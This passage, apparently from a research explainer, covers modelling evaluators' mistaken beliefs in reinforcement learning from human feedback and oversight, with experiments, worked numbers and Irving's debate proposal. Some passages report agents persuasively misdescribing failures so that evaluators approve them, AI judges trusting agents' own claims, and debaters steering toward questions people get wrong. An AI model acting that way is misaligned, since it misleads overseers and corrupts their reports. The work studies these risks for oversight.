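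Lang and Forré therefore weaken the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the true value of every behaviour and the feedback on every observation, for any values in the other model. Suppose an evaluator thinks in terms of "grasped" and "in front", while the researchers' model uses "grasped" and "at the ball", which is true in both cases. If the evaluator values grasping at 5 and being in front at 2, the researchers' model can give "at the ball" a value of 2 and "grasped" an extra 3. The researchers' model covers the evaluator's if it also represents their mistakes correctly. A model with only "at the ball" doesn't, because it can't give the two cases different values.

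If a model covers the evaluator's true belief model and is complete, any values that fit the feedback will give the right value for every behaviour. But a covering model may leave more ambiguity than the true one, so researchers may need more varied feedback to make it complete.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. One copy would read the full record of a behaviour, and its internal activity would stand in for the true features. A second copy would process what the evaluator saw, in the way the evaluator would, and its activity would stand in for the believed features. Researchers would fit a weighted sum of the second copy's activity to the feedback, then apply the same weights to the first copy's activity. The method can work with models that differ internally in some ways. For example, Network A and Network B,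 which made the same choices with different internal values, would both work because simple addition converts one network's values into the other's.

It is harder to get a capable model to represent the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator merely lacks information, such as a side view, withholding that information from the model may be enough. If the model understands more than the evaluator does, Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a version saved earlier in training. They say their "most precarious" assumption is that researchers can construct the believed features, and point out that a model may imitate people in its answers but not in its internal representations.

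Even imitating the answers may be difficult. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared human judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate change with AI judges given human-like personas. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the AI judges 78.5%, so the personas didn't reproduce people's error rate, let alone their particular mistakes. AI judges without personas scored 69.8%, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they held the same false beliefs as people.

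### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Feedback can also depend on what evaluators expect an AI system to do next. Suppose a car can take a cliff road, worth 10 if it arrives and −50 if it falls, or a longer road worth 4. An evaluator who thinks the car has a 95% chance of handling the cliff road calculates its expected value as 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 and prefers it. An evaluator who puts the chance at 80% gets −2 and prefers the longer road. They disagree even though they assign the same value to each outcome and may have watched the same clips.

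The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips adds up the rewards in each clip. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace each reward with how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour, assuming that the agent is as capable as the evaluator thinks.

The first experiment used simulated evaluators to test the effects of wrong beliefs. An agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and a share of its moves was random. The evaluators based their preferences on either the true share or a wrong one. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

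| Share of random moves | Evaluator assumes the true share | Evaluator assumes no random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 0.3 | −3.70 | −4.07 |
| 0.5 | −7.36 | −8.45 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped in this experiment, but not always. Overestimating a clumsy agent did some harm, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, the agent did better with evaluators who wrongly assumed that none were.

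Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about an agent affect real people's preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

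After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean a randomly chosen person from the crash group was more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the safe group about 66% of the time. The group that watched neither video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

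The experiment shows that a single video can change preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the video did so by changing beliefs about the car. A crash might also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of this car. Participants' comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, but they wrote them straight after watching it and may just have been describing what they saw. Showing some people a crash by a different car would help separate the two explanations. The analysis also included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, which could bias the comparison if the videos affected confidence.

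Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative examples of what the agent currently does. They warn that selected examples could manipulate evaluators instead of informing them.

### Measuring evaluators' mistakes

Researchers can measure false beliefs directly on questions with known answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely each of two answers was, questioned an AI system, and then revised their probabilities. They knew the system was usually but not always right. It was right on three of the four questions.

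Talking to the system raised the probability people assigned to its answer from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have achieved by always agreeing with it. They moved towards both its right and wrong answers, but further towards the right ones. The average shifts would take someone who started at 50% to about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall. Telling people about a possible bonus had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether the system answered similar questions better when it imitated their way of questioning, so this wasn't a direct test of paying people for correct verdicts. In a second experiment, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even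 when those answers were wrong.

Developers can correct for evaluators' errors if they know the error rates. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of successes and 30% of failures. If an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators will approve 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of its attempts, and a developer can work backwards from 55% to the true success rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes error rates like these in its estimates for AI judges, and allows the rates to differ between kinds of output. This method corrects the average approval rate but doesn't show what the judge believed about any particular attempt.

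Sometimes the pattern of an evaluator's errors suggests what its false beliefs are based on. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges of agents that operate computers. The judges wrongly accepted attempts three times as often as they wrongly rejected them, and accepting unfinished tasks made up two-thirds of their errors. They relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. A belief model for such a judge should therefore include what the agent claimed to have done. This finding doesn't show whether human evaluators are as easily persuaded.

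The UK AI Security Institute has made the study of systematic human error a research priority. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda covers cases where people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if the evaluators don't know it. Its questions include whether developers should pool several people's judgements, give more weight to confident ones, let evaluators discuss their answers, allow them more time, or provide them with AI assistants.

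Pooling evaluators' judgments helps only with some errors. If each of nine evaluators independently has a 30% chance of approving a certain miss, a majority will approve it about 10% of the time. But if the camera angle is so misleading that each has a 70% chance of approving it, a majority will approve it about 90% of the time. Likewise, weighting judgments by confidence works only if people are less confident when they are wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, doing online research made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

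### A design for checking a belief model

This example, with invented numbers, shows how researchers could validate a belief model. Maya judges clips from a simulator that records whether the hand held the ball and, if not, how far apart they were.

The researchers first measure what the evaluator can see. They show her a grasp and a miss and ask her to pick the grasp. When the gap is two centimetres and the camera is in front, she is right 76% of the time, so her d′ is about 1. With the camera at the side, she is almost always right, and her d′ is about 4.

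Maya then judges single clips from the front and approves 94% of the grasps and 70% of the two-centimetre misses. At least three things could explain why she leans towards approving. She may expect about 2.8 grasps for every miss. She may mind rejecting a real grasp about 2.8 times as much as approving a miss. Or the camera angle may make every clip look more like a grasp, by about one standard deviation of her internal noise. All three would produce the same approval rates, so the researchers make two changes, one at a time. One is to tell her credibly that half the clips show misses. The other is to pay her equally for both kinds of correct verdict, and enough to outweigh any reluctance to reject a real grasp.

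| Reason for the lean | Misses approved at first | After learning that half are misses | With equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects mostly grasps | 70% | 31% | 70% |
| She is reluctant to reject real grasps | 70% | 70% | 31% |
| Misses look like grasps to her | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With 200 misses in each condition, the standard error would be about three percentage points, so a drop to 31% would be clear. If neither change has any effect, the researchers can ask her to mark the hand's position on a plan of the scene, much as people reproduced line lengths in the experiments by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues. A real evaluator may lean for several reasons at once, in which case the researchers would fit all the conditions together.

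Next, the researchers measure her values using clips filmed from the side, where they can be fairly sure what she believes. She gives clear grasps an average of 10 points and two-centimetre misses an average of 2. From the front, she gives the same misses an average of 6.8. If p is her average degree of belief that she is seeing a grasp, then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 6.8, so p is 60%. An ordinary reward model fitted to the front-view scores would assign 6.8 points to stopping two centimetres short, whereas the belief model assigns it 2 and attributes the difference to her mistaken belief.

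This calculation assumes that Maya's scores rise in proportion to her degree of belief. To check, the researchers could toss a coin to choose between a clear grasp and a clear miss, and ask her to score the result before seeing it. If the assumption holds, she should give it 6. If she gave it less, she would be marking down uncertain cases, and the estimate of 60% would be too low.

Before testing Maya, the researchers should also use simulated evaluators to check parameter recovery for the whole procedure. They then fit the model to some of her answers and use it to predict others. They could leave all the three-centimetre gaps out of the fitting, and predict her scores from a new camera angle or after adding lines that show depth. The most informative test is to show her side views of clips she has already scored. The belief model predicts that her average score for these misses will fall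 from 6.8 to 2. A model that only learned to predict her front-view scores might do equally well on the three-centimetre gaps, but it gives no reason to expect this fall.

These tests would catch several mistakes. If the model attributed Maya's reluctance to a false expectation, it would wrongly predict that she would become stricter after learning how common misses are. If it mistook a real liking for near misses for a false belief, it would wrongly predict a fall after the side view. If it learned how she interprets one camera angle but not how she judges depth, it would fail at the new angle. But the tests could miss the effect of a feature that never varied. If every simulated hand moved smoothly, the tests wouldn't show that Maya dislikes jerky movements, and the model could misjudge her feedback on a jerky robot.

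### Where nobody can check the truth

The main objection to such a design is that developers most need belief models for behaviour they can't check, and evaluators may make different mistakes there. Maya's errors about two-centimetre gaps may be little help in predicting how she would judge a long security audit by an AI system that knows far more than she does.

Evaluators' error rates can change even between versions of the same system. Suppose a new agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, compared with 50% for the old one, but describes its failures more persuasively, so evaluators approve 50% of them instead of 30%. If evaluators still approve 80% of successes, they will approve 62% of the new agent's attempts. A developer who corrects this figure using the old error rates will estimate a success rate of 64% and conclude that the worse agent is better. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026),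 which analyses this problem for AI judges, notes that testing more tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

This could easily happen, because training rewards agents for whatever evaluators approve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites evidence that training an AI system on human feedback can make people approve more of its failures. It also cites a study in which recalibrating AI judges did not transfer. Developers can check a sample of each new version's outputs against the truth, but this works only where they can establish the truth with enough effort.

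Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to oversee AI systems without knowing which questions people get wrong. Irving considers debates in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer some of the questions. If we assume that people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, the system arguing against the claim may replace up to 1% of the human answers with any others. The claim then wins only if the argument for it survives errors in any 1% of the answers.

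However, the assumption has to specify which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards those questions, and people would then be wrong about nearly everything they were asked. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure the error rate for questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes find more accurate answers to compare with. When they can't, developers could allow for the highest error rate that still leaves the system useful, though Irving admits this "isn't amazing".

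Researchers can partly imitate the difficult cases by hiding information from evaluators while keeping it themselves. Recchia and colleagues did this by asking non-experts about law and medicine, and limiting Maya to the front camera has the same effect. Such experiments can show how people respond to a persuasive system that knows more than they do. But the researchers must know the answers, so they can't include a kind of flaw that no expert has noticed. Lang and Forré's theory has the same gap. If no evaluator ever believes that a certain flaw is present, researchers can't learn from feedback how bad evaluators would think it was, unless they can work this out from other knowledge of the evaluators' values.
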